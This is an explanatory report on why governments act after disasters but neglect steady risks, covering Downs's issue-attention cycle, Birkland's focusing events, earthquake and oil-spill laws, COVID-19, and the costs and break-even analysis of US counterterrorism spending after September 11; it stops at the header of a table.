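# Why governments act after disasters and neglect known risks

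## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Governments often spend money and pass laws on a danger soon after it causes a disaster, but do little about it in the years before, and little again after some quiet years. Researchers in political science, economics and psychology have studied this pattern in terrorism, nuclear power, gun violence and natural hazards such as floods. The wreck of the oil tanker *Exxon Valdez* off Alaska in 1989 is a typical case. Congress had long been deadlocked over oil spills. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) recounts how the spill broke the deadlock. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 substantially changed how the United States prevents and responds to spills.

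The claim is that governments act in a surge after a disaster but neglect the risk before it and again once the surge has passed. Some people complain about the surge because they think a new security programme is wasteful, and others complain about the neglect because they wanted a levee built ten years ago. Both groups assume that the danger hardly changed, so something else must explain why the government acted when it did. They may well be right in a given case, but showing this takes more evidence than they usually offer.

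### Risk, salience and agenda

Underlying risk is the chance that a harm occurs in a given period multiplied by its size, whether or not the harm has happened lately. Suppose a river town has a 1-in-50 chance each year of a flood that would do $1 billion of damage. Its underlying risk is 2 percent of $1 billion, or $20 million a year. This risk is the same the year before a flood and the year after, provided that the residents rebuild what they lost. The US Geological Survey explains that the chance of a flood is the same each year, whatever happened the year before.

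The risk is easy to neglect because a council that spends nothing on flood defence for ten years will most likely see no such flood. The chance of avoiding one is 0.98 to the power of ten, or about 82 percent. The expected damage over those ten years is still $200 million.

FEMA, the US federal disaster agency, uses a closely related measure called *Expected Annual Loss*, which is the average yearly loss in dollars from natural hazards. FEMA calculates this by multiplying exposure (roughly, the value of what is at risk) by how often the hazard strikes in a year and by the share of exposed value that past events have destroyed.

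Salience is how prominent a risk is in the minds of the public, the press or officials at a given time. It can rise sharply within hours even though the risk itself has not changed, and it often falls again afterward. An attention cycle is a rapid rise in attention to a problem, followed by a decline while the problem remains largely unsolved. The economist Anthony Downs described the stages of this cycle in 1972.

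The agenda is the limited set of problems that a government is seriously considering at a given time. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, describes policymakers everywhere as facing far more problems than their attention and resources can cover, so most problems wait. *Agenda-Setting*, a textbook chapter on the European Union, gives the example of overweight and related illnesses, which were an apparent problem long before the EU took it up in 2005. The chapter treats attention as necessary for action. Attention is not sufficient, however, since oil spills were on the agenda for years without producing a law.

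### The argument in four premises

With these terms in hand, the claim that governments react to disasters and not to dangers becomes an argument that one can check piece by piece:

1. **Steady risk.** The underlying risk was about the same before and after the disaster.
2. **Raised attention.** Attention to the risk jumped after the disaster.
3. **Policy response.** Spending or regulation followed.
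4. **No better reason.** Nothing explains the response better than the jump in attention.

Therefore, policy followed salience and not risk.

The response may still have been justified. In the river town, a levee that halved the chance of a flood might save $10 million a year on average. If the levee costs $6 million a year, it is worth building both before and after the flood. If it costs $15 million a year, it is not worth building at either time. A town that builds only after the flood has therefore made a mistake, but one has to compare costs with benefits to know whether the mistake was building the levee or delaying it. Much of the dispute over "overreaction" comes from skipping this comparison.

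To show that a risk was steady, a researcher needs a record that begins long before the disaster. Floods have such records. USGS runs more than 7,500 streamgages, stations that measure a river's height and flow. Its *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row* explains how hydrologists use the highest flow of every year at a streamgage to estimate how likely a flood of a given size is. Gun deaths are also well recorded. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) puts mass shootings at about 0.13 percent of all US gun deaths between 1989 and 2014. There were more than 30,000 gun deaths a year, so one more such shooting barely changes the total. Nobody has a comparable series for reactor meltdowns or very large terrorist attacks. For these, whether the risk stayed about the same is often a judgement, and the disaster itself is some evidence of how large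 the risk had been all along.

One premise of the claim is that disasters raise attention. This is true of famous disasters, which became famous because they drew attention, but not of many others. Fetzer and Garg (2025) tracked 135 million news articles from 466 sources in 123 countries and found that foreign coverage rises after disasters, but very unevenly. Earthquakes, accidents and wildfires get a great deal of coverage, while floods, droughts and extreme temperatures get less. DeLeo and colleagues also stress that many disasters never set off the mobilisation that changes an agenda. A researcher who studies only well-known disasters is therefore selecting cases where attention jumped, and will overestimate how regular the pattern is.

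Policy responses are on the public record, but a new law does not prove that anyone learned from the disaster. According to DeLeo and colleagues, many post-disaster laws simply send more money to existing agencies and programmes without closely examining whether those programmes work.

The remaining premise, that there was no better reason, is much the hardest to show. A researcher can test the other three by measuring something, but testing this one means ruling out rival explanations, and the researcher can never be sure of having considered them all. Relief spending, the money that governments spend after a disaster on compensation, rescue and recovery, goes up because people have lost their homes, so salience isn't needed to explain the increase. Officials may have discovered a fault that they did not know about. Or a majority may have wanted the new measure for years and lacked only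 the opportunity to pass it. Luca and colleagues raise this last possibility about their own results, so they decline to conclude that politicians overreact to mass shootings.

One way to test the effect of attention is to find cases where it varied for reasons unrelated to need. In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, Eisensee and Strömberg studied about 5,000 natural disasters outside the United States between 1968 and 2002. They found that American officials were less likely to grant relief when a disaster coincided with the Olympic Games or when other big stories filled the evening news, even after the analysis accounted for the numbers of people killed and affected. Other news does not change how much harm a disaster does, so need cannot explain the difference in relief, and it is hard to see what could apart from attention.

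This is strong evidence, but it concerns an unusual kind of decision. In the years that Eisensee and Strömberg studied, an ambassador could declare a disaster and release up to $25,000 immediately, and larger sums were decided later. A legislature that rewrites its gun laws or a ministry that closes reactors faces organised opponents and much larger costs. Attention may matter less in those decisions, or it may matter more.

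### Measuring attention

Researchers mostly measure attention with polls, news coverage or legislative hearings, which roughly correspond to the public, the press and officials.

The standard poll question asks people to name the most important problem facing the country. Gallup has asked Americans this since the 1940s, and researchers use the share who name an issue, such as terrorism, to measure its salience. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, argues that this share mixes up how much a person cares about an issue (*I*) with how bad the situation seems (*P*). An issue is an important problem to the degree *I* × *P*, and the respondent names the issue with the highest product. Someone who cares intensely about national defence may never mention it, because defence seems to be in good order.

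How often people name one issue also depends on every other issue. Terrorism can drop out of the responses because people have stopped worrying about it or because a recession worries them more. In Gallup's figures from 1945 to 2000, Wlezien found that combined mentions of economic and foreign problems were almost a mirror image of mentions of everything else. The political science site Good Authority gives the example of a hot summer, which can push crime and health care out of people's answers even though neither has improved. Changing the wording does not seem to help much. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, compared the usual question about the most important problem with one about the most important *issue* and got strikingly similar answers.

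Mixing *I* and *P* is a limited problem here, because salience in this report means prominence, not how deeply people care. Competition between issues is a bigger problem. If the poll figure falls two years after a disaster, people may have forgotten the disaster, or another issue may simply have become more prominent.

News coverage is easier to count. Luca and colleagues added up the seconds that the evening news programmes of ABC, CBS and NBC gave to gun stories in the ten days from each mass shooting. Eisensee and Strömberg recorded whether each disaster appeared on the network news between two days before it and forty days after, and only about a tenth did. DeLeo and colleagues counted *New York Times* stories per quarter to follow attention to epidemics.

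Hearings are the closest measure of the agenda itself because committee time is scarce and members choose how to use it, though they can still hold a hearing just for show. The Policy Agendas Project (2025) records every congressional hearing since 1946 and codes each one by topic, so researchers can count the hearings on a given subject each year.

### Measuring policy

Researchers can track policy through bills, laws and budgets. The Comparative Agendas Project publishes topic-coded records of more than 460,000 bills introduced in Congress between 1947 and 2016, along with public laws, executive orders and yearly budget authority adjusted for inflation.

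The answer can depend on which measure is used. A single legislator can introduce a bill for the sake of a headline and let it die. In the fifty states between 1990 and 2014, Luca and colleagues counted 20,409 firearm bills and 3,199 firearm laws, or about one law for every six bills. They found that a mass shooting raised the number of firearm bills in its state by about 15 percent in the following year. In *Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings?*, Chen and Kappelman (2025) instead examined how 14,585 state legislators voted on gun bills from 2011 to 2022. They found that a mass shooting in a legislator's own district did not measurably change that legislator's position. Their estimate is near zero, and precise enough to rule out an effect larger than about a fifth of a standard deviation (the typical spread among legislators).

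These findings are compatible, because legislators can write more bills after a shooting without changing how they vote. But people who look only at the number of bills will reach a different conclusion about whether policy responds to mass shootings than people who look only at the votes.

Total disaster spending can also be misleading, because a jump in it may be nearly all relief. Only preparedness spending, the money governments spend before a disaster to prevent it or reduce its damage, bears on whether a government has begun to take the next flood seriously.

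### Why a before-and-after comparison is not enough

The obvious test is to compare policy in the year before a disaster with policy in the year after, but other things also change between those years. For example, most American state legislatures work in two-year terms that begin in odd-numbered years, and their members introduce more bills in the first year of a term than in the second. After a shooting in 2012, we would therefore expect more gun bills in 2013 even if the shooting had no effect on legislators.

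The remedy is to use a comparison group of places that the disaster did not touch but that had the same economy and national politics over the same period. Suppose a state with a mass shooting goes from 14 gun bills to 21, while states without one go from 14 to 18. Comparing the state only with its own past would suggest that the shooting led to seven extra bills. Four of those would have come anyway, so the better estimate is three. Economists call this method difference-in-differences, and both gun studies use it. Luca and colleagues' actual estimate is 2.4 extra bills for an average state.

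The method works only if the affected and unaffected places would otherwise have followed similar trends. Luca and colleagues tested whether any of 32 economic, demographic and policy variables predicted where mass shootings occur. Only unemployment did, and since high unemployment goes with fewer gun bills, it would have hidden the effect rather than created it. They also ran the analysis 1,000 times with randomly placed, imaginary shootings to check that the method does not find effects where there are none.

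Using a comparison group can also understate a disaster's effect, because it removes any response that the affected and unaffected places share. If a shooting in one state leads legislators in all fifty to write bills, the extra bills elsewhere raise the baseline and shrink the measured effect, which is why Luca and colleagues think their figure may be too low. The problem is worse for the largest disasters. The attacks of September 11, 2001 alarmed the whole United States at once, so researchers have no unaffected states to use as a comparison and must use other countries or other risks, which are much less comparable.

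## How public attention to a risk rises and fades

Attention to a problem can rise and fall for many reasons, so it helps to know how it usually behaves before judging how a disaster affected it. The best-known account is Anthony Downs's *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), written when Americans had suddenly become interested in pollution. Downs pointed out that public attitudes had changed much faster than the environment itself. He explained this by proposing that most major domestic problems go through an "issue-attention cycle".

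### The five stages

The stages vary in length but, according to Downs, almost always come in this order:

1. **Pre-problem stage.** A bad condition exists and some experts or interest groups may be alarmed, but the public pays little attention.
2. **Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.** Dramatic events, such as the American riots of 1965 to 1967, make the public aware of the problem. People are frightened, but they also feel confident that society can solve the problem fairly soon.
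3. **Realising the cost of significant progress.** People learn that a solution would take a lot of money and would require large groups to give something up. Cars cause smog and traffic jams, for example, but millions of people like having them.
4. **Gradual decline of intense public interest.** Attention drifts away.
5. **Post-problem stage.** The problem gets less attention than at its peak, with occasional revivals.

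Downs attributes the decline mainly to people realising how much they would have to give up to solve the problem. Some get discouraged, some find the subject threatening and avoid thinking about it, and some get bored. Most feel a mixture of these. By then another problem is usually entering its own stage of alarmed discovery, and it attracts more attention because it is newer.

Losing interest because of cost is different from forgetting, and it can be sensible. Residents of the river town who demand a levee in the week after a flood may want it less when they learn the price. If the levee would cost more than it saves, they are right to stop asking for it.

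Downs also thought that conditions are usually far worse in the "pre-problem stage" than they are by the time the public takes an interest, so attention tends to arrive when a problem is already shrinking. He gave racism, poverty and malnutrition in the United States as examples. He offered no measurements, however, and his examples are social conditions that can improve over decades, whereas the chance of an earthquake does not fall while the public ignores it.

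Not every problem goes through the cycle. Those that do tend to have three features:

- Most people do not suffer from the problem. Even for poverty and unemployment, Downs put the share who did at usually under 15 percent of the population.
- The arrangements that cause the suffering benefit a majority or a powerful minority. American car owners and highway lobbies, for instance, gained from rules that kept fuel taxes from paying for public transport.
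- The problem is not exciting, or is no longer exciting. Riots held the public's attention while television showed them every night, and interest in their causes fell sharply afterward.

Simonpoli (2023) applies the cycle to Europe's 2015 migrant crisis and the invasion of Ukraine. The paper quotes the reasoning behind the last of these features: people consume news largely as entertainment, so a problem loses its audience once it stops being dramatic.

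Many disaster risks fit this description fairly well. Floods harm a small part of the population in any one year, building on a floodplain benefits landowners and developers, and a river at its normal height is dull to watch on television. Terrorism fits less well, because it is hard to name a large group that benefits from its causes.

Downs argued that the agencies, programmes and policies governments create when public attention peaks almost always persist, and often do some good after the public has moved on. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, created as part of President Johnson's "War on Poverty". By 1972 poverty had faded as a public issue, but the office still existed and many of its programmes had worked, though with far less money than it would take to reduce poverty decisively. He therefore expected problems that had been through the cycle to receive more attention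 and effort, on average, than problems the public had never discovered. A fall in public attention doesn't prove that a risk is being neglected, since a competent agency may still be working on it.

### How well the cycle fits the record

Downs relied on his own impressions of American politics. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested them by using the official manual of the US government to count the times the federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation, and found 2,071 between 1933 and 1982. Peters and Hogwood chose organisations over budgets because a budget can grow without anyone paying attention, for instance when more people become entitled to a benefit.

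Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. Public works, agriculture and commerce peaked in the 1930s, defence in the 1940s, welfare and transport in the 1960s, and energy and the environment in the 1970s. Some peaks were much sharper than others. The 1970s accounted for 67 percent of all activity on the environment, while the busiest decade for natural resources accounted for only 29 percent of activity in that area.

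Peters and Hogwood then compared these peaks with 79 Gallup polls that asked about the most important problem facing the country. Twelve policy areas appeared in the answers. Organisational activity peaked in the same decade as public concern in seven of them, in the following decade in four, and earlier only in social welfare. With five decades in the comparison, chance alone would produce about two or three matches in twelve, so the two do seem connected. The connection is weaker for brand-new organisations, whose numbers peaked before public concern in three areas.

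This gives some support to the premise that policy responds to attention, but the study compares whole decades, which can hide the order of events. If the government created an agency in 1971 and public concern peaked in 1978, the two would count as simultaneous. The study also doesn't measure risk, so attention and policy may match because both respond to a real danger. In the 1940s, for example, Americans and their government both concentrated on defence because there was a world war.

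The results also support the prediction about lasting institutions. In five areas that Peters and Hogwood could follow before and after a peak, activity was on average 66 percent higher after it. The increase varied widely between areas. Activity in welfare more than doubled, while transport had 22 organisational changes in the decade after its peak, compared with about 20 in each of the decades before it.

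Some issues do not follow the cycle. Each decade's share of the total activity on education went from 10 percent in the 1930s to 37 percent in the 1970s without ever falling, although a decline may have come after the data end. Economic and foreign problems can also stay prominent for a long time. Attention to wars rises and falls, but a drop in attention is evidence of the cycle only if the problem is still there. Peters and Hogwood point out that World War II could not have faded from view in the way that ecology might. It ended, and some defence organisations closed because the country no longer needed them.

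Peters and Hogwood also found that Downs never made clear whether the government acts before or after the public realises what a solution would cost. The order matters because there may never be a law if the public realises the cost first. If a law comes first, then by the time interest fades there is an agency with staff, a budget and clients who will defend it.

Downs's prediction was only partly right even for the environment, his original example. Reviewing later American research in *Dynamics in Attention to Environmental Problems*, Breeman and Timmermans (2017) note that public interest peaked and declined, but political attention did not disappear. Once environmental agencies existed, they kept producing policy at a fairly steady rate. Breeman and Timmermans suspect that Downs overestimated how closely politicians follow the public mood.

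Their own study measured how much space the environment took up in the annual government speeches of Denmark, the Netherlands, Britain and Spain, and in the conclusions of European Union summits. They did find cycles. In Denmark, for example, attention peaked in 1981, dropped, and peaked again in 1988 over pollution from farming. But they also concluded that national attention had declined as the environment became more of a European matter, a shift that a researcher who studied only one national government could mistake for a loss of interest.

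Other critics, whose objections Gupta and Jenkins-Smith discussed in 2015, complain that the cycle has too many stages and ignores links between issues. For example, a hurricane may revive interest in insurance or building standards, or draw attention away from them. It seems fair to treat the rise and fall of attention as a common pattern but to be sceptical of the exact sequence of stages.

### What counts as a focusing event

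Downs says little about what starts a cycle, mentioning only a dramatic series of events or "other reasons". The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in 1984 for the push that gets officials to notice a problem. He used it loosely, to include disasters, powerful symbols and a policymaker's personal experiences.

Another political scientist, Thomas Birkland, wanted a definition that researchers could test. Birkland, Camilleri and Warnement (2014), in *Idea Emergence Agenda Change, and Learning*, restate the one he published in 1997. A potential focusing event meets five conditions:

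- It is sudden.
- It is relatively rare.
- It does harm, or reveals the possibility of greater harm in the future.
- The harm falls, or could fall, on a particular place or community of interest.
- Policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time.

Harm draws much more attention when it is concentrated in a single event. Birkland and colleagues cite Kingdon's example of a plane crash that kills 200 people, which gets more attention than 200 car accidents, even if each accident kills one person. Attention also depends on whether the public and officials learn of a problem at the same time, because officials who hear of it first have time to decide how to present it or whether to mention it.

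An event is called a "potential" focusing event because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention it will attract. The word also keeps the theory from being circular. If a focusing event were defined as any event that drew a lot of attention, the premise that such events raise attention would be true by definition and could not be tested.

A slow crisis, such as a drought or rising sea levels, lacks the suddenness that draws public attention. It appears as gradually worsening statistics, which government specialists usually follow long before the public does.

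A scandal may break suddenly, but it usually exposes an old problem that some insiders knew about all along. For example, a newspaper might cause a scandal by revealing that a company hid faults in its pipelines for ten years. An explosion in one of those pipelines would be a focusing event, and it might well lead to the scandal.

Near misses are harder to classify. Two airliners that almost collide harm nobody, but the event can still meet the definition by revealing a greater harm that might follow. The usual obstacle is that the pilots and the regulator know about a near miss at once, while passengers may hear of it much later or never.

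### Why earthquakes changed more laws than hurricanes

An event can meet the definition and still change nothing. In *After Disaster*, Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents and concluded that each type produces its own kind of politics. His model explains attention by how much news coverage the event gets, how much death and damage it causes, how many people it affects, how many groups mobilise, and whether the debate is favourable or hostile to existing policy.

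Earthquakes and hurricanes make a useful comparison because both are natural hazards that can wreck a city. In a lecture, Birkland (2005), in *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards*, listed the American laws and programmes that he linked to particular earthquakes. These are some of them:

| Earthquake | What followed |
|---|---|
| Long Beach, 1933 | The Field Act on safer school buildings and the Riley Act (both 1933) |
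| San Fernando, 1971 | Zoning around earthquake faults (1972), hospital safety rules (1973), a state Seismic Safety Commission (1975) |
| Mexico City, 1985 | The California Earthquake Hazards Reduction Act and a law on essential public buildings (both 1986) |
| Loma Prieta, 1989 | Bonds to strengthen public buildings and a hazard-mapping law (both 1990) |
| Northridge, 1994 | A programme to strengthen or replace hospitals (1994) |

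The Mexico City earthquake destroyed no homes in California, so a need for relief cannot explain why California passed laws the next year. It also did not obviously make an earthquake in California more likely. Attention is a plausible explanation, though engineers may also have learned from seeing which buildings fell down.

Birkland found only one hurricane with a comparable effect on state policy, Andrew in 1992. It exposed shoddy construction and poor enforcement of building codes in southern Florida. The state tightened both the code and its enforcement, set up a catastrophe fund, and later added a $10 million-a-year programme to reduce hurricane losses. The premise that governments have no better reason to act after a disaster than before it looks doubtful here, since the storm revealed specific faults and officials set about correcting them.

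Birkland gives several reasons for the difference:

- **Experts.** Earthquakes have a large community of seismologists and engineers, who kept pressing for a national programme. The comparable community for hurricanes was small.
- **Warning.** Forecasters can see a hurricane coming, so people prepare, evacuate and get used to it. Nobody can give such a warning of an earthquake, which makes people dread it more.
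- **Location.** Many large earthquakes have struck California, where the same institutions could learn from each of them. Large hurricanes are fewer and hit different places.
- **Remedies.** Engineers can make buildings resist shaking. Reducing hurricane damage relies more on restricting where people build, which is generally unpopular.

Experts may matter most in the years without a disaster. Neither earthquakes nor hurricanes have a mass movement pressing for action, a situation the political scientist Peter May calls "policy without publics". In congressional hearings about a specific disaster, witnesses on both hazards talked mostly about relief. In hearings not about a particular event, earthquake witnesses discussed the national programme for reducing earthquake risk, while hurricane witnesses still talked about relief. Congress created the earthquake programme in 1977 but did not create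 a similar one for windstorms until 2004. According to Birkland's *Lessons of Disaster*, Congress modelled the windstorm programme on the earthquake one and created it in the same law that renewed the earthquake programme.

The comparison covers only two hazards, which differ in at least four ways, so it cannot show how much each difference contributed. But it makes it hard to believe that damage alone decides what governments do.

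Some people also work to keep a disaster off the agenda. Boosters played down the danger after earthquakes in San Francisco in 1906 and Santa Barbara in 1925. By 1933, visible damage in the Los Angeles area had made denial difficult.

The effect of an event can also take years to appear. The 1977 law addressed concerns raised by several events, including the Alaska earthquake of 1964 and the San Fernando earthquake of 1971. A study that looked only for laws passed within a year of each earthquake would have missed it. Birkland and colleagues suggest that experience builds up over several disasters until one is compelling enough to prompt a serious search for solutions. Earlier attacks on aircraft, for example, had produced many of the ideas that governments adopted after September 11.

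### The *Exxon Valdez* and the law that was waiting

The *Exxon Valdez* spill ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil spills. Birkland credits public outrage over the visible damage, and contrasts the spill with the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, whose effects were much less tangible. The spill also gave people someone to blame, though a great many groups argued over the cause, with explanations ranging from an act of God to a drunken captain to government interference.

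The spill fits very well with the premises that an event raises attention and prompts a policy response. DeLeo and colleagues add that it left lasting institutions, which they contrast with the fading interest that Downs emphasised.

Kurtz (2004), in *Coastal Oil Pollution*, argues that the *Exxon Valdez* spill alone does not explain the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. The law's provisions on coastal spills had sat for decades in a few industry-friendly congressional subcommittees, and in his view the crisis freed them only in combination with other short-term and long-term factors. The spill therefore explains why Congress acted in 1990 better than it explains what the law contained, since many of the provisions were older than the disaster and people had wanted them for unrelated reasons.

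### COVID-19 as a test of the definition

Many commentators called the COVID-19 pandemic a focusing event. DeLeo and colleagues, including Birkland, checked it against Birkland's definition and found that the pandemic mostly did not fit. It was harmful and relatively rare, but its harm was worldwide and it did not strike suddenly, as an earthquake does. Chinese officials reported a cluster of infections on December 31, 2019. The United States reported its first case on January 20 and its first known community spread in late February.

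People learned of the virus at different times. The US Food and Drug Administration issued emergency testing protocols on January 4, two days before the *New York Times* first reported on the virus. Widespread coverage began only in February and March.

DeLeo and colleagues found that COVID-19 had a larger effect on news coverage and congressional discussion than SARS, Ebola, avian influenza or swine influenza. They used quarterly counts of news stories and of entries in the *Congressional Record*, the transcript of what members say in Congress. Attention depended on more than the number of cases. They estimated that entries in the *Record* rose by almost 70 percent for every 1.7 million COVID-19 cases worldwide, and by 32 percent for every eight human cases of avian influenza. Avian influenza never infected more than 120 people in a year, so Congress was presumably worried about what the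 virus might become.

An event can therefore dominate the agenda without meeting Birkland's definition. In response, DeLeo and colleagues classify events by how fast the harm accumulates and how long it lasts. Most natural disasters and terrorist attacks are fast and short. Avian influenza was slow and long, which gave officials time to prepare. The Ebola outbreaks of the 1990s and 2000s were slow and short, and American policymakers largely ignored them. COVID-19 was fast and long. When cases multiply within weeks, the public stops following each statistic and treats the outbreak as a single event.

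A long crisis can give legislators several chances to change policy, but they may use them to respond to the emergency itself. Congress passed eleven laws on COVID-19 between March and August 2020, including a $2 trillion relief package, and DeLeo and colleagues found nothing in them designed to prevent another pandemic. Their data end that August, too early to show whether Congress turned to prevention later or how attention faded.

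COVID-19 is also a poor example of policy following public attention while risk stays the same, because the danger from the virus grew week by week in early 2020. The long-run chance of a pandemic may not have changed much between 2019 and 2020, but people who paid more attention to the virus in March than in January were responding to a real increase in danger.

The pandemic may have reduced public interest in other disasters. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing*, published in 2026, used Google searches to measure public interest in 18 hurricanes over a year. Six came before the pandemic, six during it and six after. Interest was significantly lower for the hurricanes during the pandemic, and it was still lower for those after it. The proposed explanation is that large amounts of information and misinformation, along with political polarisation, have weakened the effect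 of disasters and of the stories advocates tell about them.

The drop during the pandemic is not very surprising, because COVID-19 competed for the same attention. The drop afterward is harder to explain that way. But hurricanes differ greatly in strength and in where they land, so one or two exceptional storms can shift an average of six. Google also reports searches for a topic as a share of all searches, so its figures can fall when people search more for other things. If the decline is real, evidence from earlier decades will overstate how much attention the next hurricane is likely to get.

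## Security spending after September 11

The attacks of September 11, 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, and over the next decade the United States roughly quadrupled its yearly spending on preventing terrorism at home. Before the attacks, auditors and commissions had repeatedly asked for better airport security, but the government had been slow to provide it. Aviation security is therefore a good case for examining whether governments neglect a risk before a disaster and overspend on it afterward.

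### Warnings before 2001

In July 1996, TWA Flight 800 exploded near Long Island. Many people believed a bomb had destroyed it, and eight days later the government set up a commission under Vice President Al Gore, according to FlightGlobal. The explosion turned out to be an accident, so although it drew attention to terrorism, it was not evidence that terrorism had become more likely. *Assessing the Costs and Benefits of United States Homeland Security Spending* (Stewart and Mueller, 2008) cites an estimate that the airport security measures introduced soon afterward cost $200 million to $300 million per life saved. American regulators typically accept costs of $1 million to $10 million per life saved.

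The White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security, usually called the Gore Commission, published its final report in February 1997. It urged the government to treat aviation security as a national security issue and spend about $100 million a year on equipment. It also called for fingerprint checks on airport staff, computer profiling of passengers, and certification of the private companies that screened passengers for the airlines.

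Some of this happened quickly. Congress paid for bomb-detection machines and 114 new dog teams, and in 1998 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required airlines to use computer profiling. Certification, which Congress had ordered in 1996, took much longer. At a U.S. Senate hearing before the attacks, a senator complained that the FAA did not plan to finish the rule until May 2001, and said, "Five years is too long to wait." Mead (2001) reported in *Status of Airline Security After September 11, 2001* that the FAA was ready to issue the rule in the week of September 10, 2001. The Transportation Department then postponed it again to reconsider the requirements.

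Airport screening needed improvement. *Aviation Security* (2001), testimony that GAO, Congress's audit office, gave nine days after the attacks, reports that screeners missed 13 percent of dangerous objects in tests in 1978 and 20 percent in 1987. Detection got worse in the 1990s. Staff turnover at the 19 largest airports averaged 126 percent a year, and screeners often started on lower pay than the airport's fast-food workers. Government investigators testing eight major airports got into secure areas in 68 percent of their attempts. GAO's witness told senators that earlier tragedies had led to hearings and studies, but little lasting resolve "as the memory of the crisis recedes".

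Forgetting was only part of the problem. The Village Voice reports that the major airlines opposed most of the measures proposed after the 1988 bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 as unnecessary, expensive and unpleasant for passengers. The 9/11 Commission's staff blamed slow rulemaking and the FAA's conflicting duties to regulate and promote the airlines. Their paper *The Aviation Security System and the 9/11 Attacks* adds that nobody had hijacked or bombed an American airliner in over a decade, and that many officials took this as proof that screening worked. The river town's council could make the same mistake after ten years without a flood.

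It is doubtful that the delayed reforms would have stopped the attacks. The commission's staff thought that the hijackers probably carried small knives, and the rules allowed blades shorter than four inches. A well-trained screener who found such a knife would have handed it back. The airlines singled out nine of the nineteen hijackers, seven through computer profiling and two for inadequate identification. But they used the results only to decide whose checked bags needed extra care, because the FAA was worried about bombs. The Gore Commission had also worried mostly about bombs.

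Other measures might have helped more. People had repeatedly urged the airlines to reinforce cockpit doors, and armed air marshals flew almost entirely on international routes. The FAA had considered a suicide hijacking by March 1998 but told airlines and airports in 2000 and early 2001 that it had no sign of any group planning one. According to UPI's *New Sept. 11 report shows U.S. blunders* (2005), the FAA also warned airports in the spring of 2001 that a hijacker who wanted to die in a spectacular explosion would probably prefer a domestic flight.

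So the danger was known, at least in outline. Birkland, in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era*, argues that the attacks added little information about the risk of terrorism but greatly changed how the public saw it. This supports the premise that the risk was steady, but officials had not seriously prepared for this kind of attack and had good reason to revise their defences after it.

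### What the United States spent

The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart have tried to work out whether the new spending was worth its cost. In *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* (2014), they estimate that the country spent about $25 billion a year on domestic counterterrorism before the attacks, and that by 2010 the annual figure had risen by $75 billion, after adjusting for inflation. Federal agencies account for $50 billion of the increase, domestic intelligence for $15 billion, and state and local governments for $10 billion.

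*Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (Mueller and Stewart, 2011) puts the added cost of homeland security in the decade after September 11 at more than $1 trillion. Governments and businesses spent $690 billion of this directly on security. The other $417 billion, which people often count as spending too, consists of indirect costs, such as $100 billion for the time passengers lost in airport screening and $245 billion for lost output and consumer welfare. The total excludes the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

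Airport security has some surprisingly large indirect effects. Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2007) compared airports that introduced baggage screening at different times and found that it reduced passenger numbers by about 6 percent. Some of those people presumably drove instead, which is more dangerous than flying. Mueller and Stewart cite an estimate that airport delays and costs lead to 500 or more extra road deaths a year. If that is right, airport security has to prevent at least that many deaths each year to avoid a net loss of life.

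### Deaths and public concern

Stewart and Mueller reported in 2008 that terrorism killed 3,338 people in the United States between 1970 and 2001. The September 11 attacks and the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing accounted for 3,194 of these deaths. The remaining 144 average between four and five a year.

*Countering Terrorism in the United States* (2022), Mueller's chapter in a Cato Institute policy handbook, gives about five deaths a year from Islamist terrorists since September 11 and seven or eight from far-right and racist ones. The total of about twelve may not be a meaningful rise from the earlier figure of about five, because the two counts use somewhat different definitions. In most years, before and after 2001, terrorists have killed very few people in the United States. Since 1970, including September 11, an American's average chance of dying in a terrorist attack has been about 1 in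 4 million a year, compared with about 1 in 8,000 for a traffic accident.

How much Americans' concern about terrorism rose depends on the survey question. The share who called international terrorism a "critical threat" rose only from 84 percent in 1998 to 91 percent after the attacks. But people can call something a critical threat without thinking about it much, and in the late 1990s, 78 percent thought that poor maintenance endangered airliners more than terrorism did. Gallup's question about the country's most important problem measures salience better. In October 2001, 46 percent of Americans named terrorism, and by November 2015 only 3 percent did. The figure jumped to 16 percent the next month, after attacks in Paris and San Bernardino.

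### How many deaths the spending would have to prevent

Analysts can assess whether the spending is worthwhile without knowing how many attacks it has stopped. In a break-even calculation, they work out how much good the spending would have to do to cover its cost, then judge whether that much is plausible.

Mueller's handbook chapter does this with lives. It values each life saved from terrorism at $15 million, following a study for the Department of Homeland Security, and the numbers imply spending of about $72 billion a year:

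$72 billion ÷ $15 million = 4,800 lives a year

The spending would therefore have to prevent 4,800 deaths a year, more than one and a half times the toll of September 11. Terrorists have killed about twelve people a year since then. The $15 million figure also favors the security agencies, since it is about twice the value the government commonly puts on a life.

Twelve people died with the security in place. To judge the spending, we need to know how many would have died without it, which nobody observed. Similarly, a town may have no flood deaths for fifty years because it has a good levee, so the absence of deaths would be a poor reason to remove it.

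In their 2014 article, Mueller and Stewart assume that all security measures together, including those from before 2001 and the public's extra vigilance, prevent 95 percent of the harm from terrorism. If that is right and twelve people still die each year, 240 would die each year with no security at all. Mueller and Stewart credit the new spending with preventing 50 percent of the harm, or 120 deaths a year. To prevent 4,800 deaths a year, the new spending would have to stop about 399 of every 400 deaths that would occur without it.

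This makes the spending look very hard to defend in an ordinary year. It leaves out catastrophic years, however, and it counts only deaths. Mueller and Stewart deal with both problems by repeating the calculation with whole attacks, including property damage and economic losses. The number of attacks that would have to be coming each year is the cost of the security divided by the loss per attack times the share of the risk that the security removes. For $75 billion a year and a 50 percent reduction, the results are:

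| Type of attack | Loss per attack | Attacks that would have to be coming | Attacks the new spending would have to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
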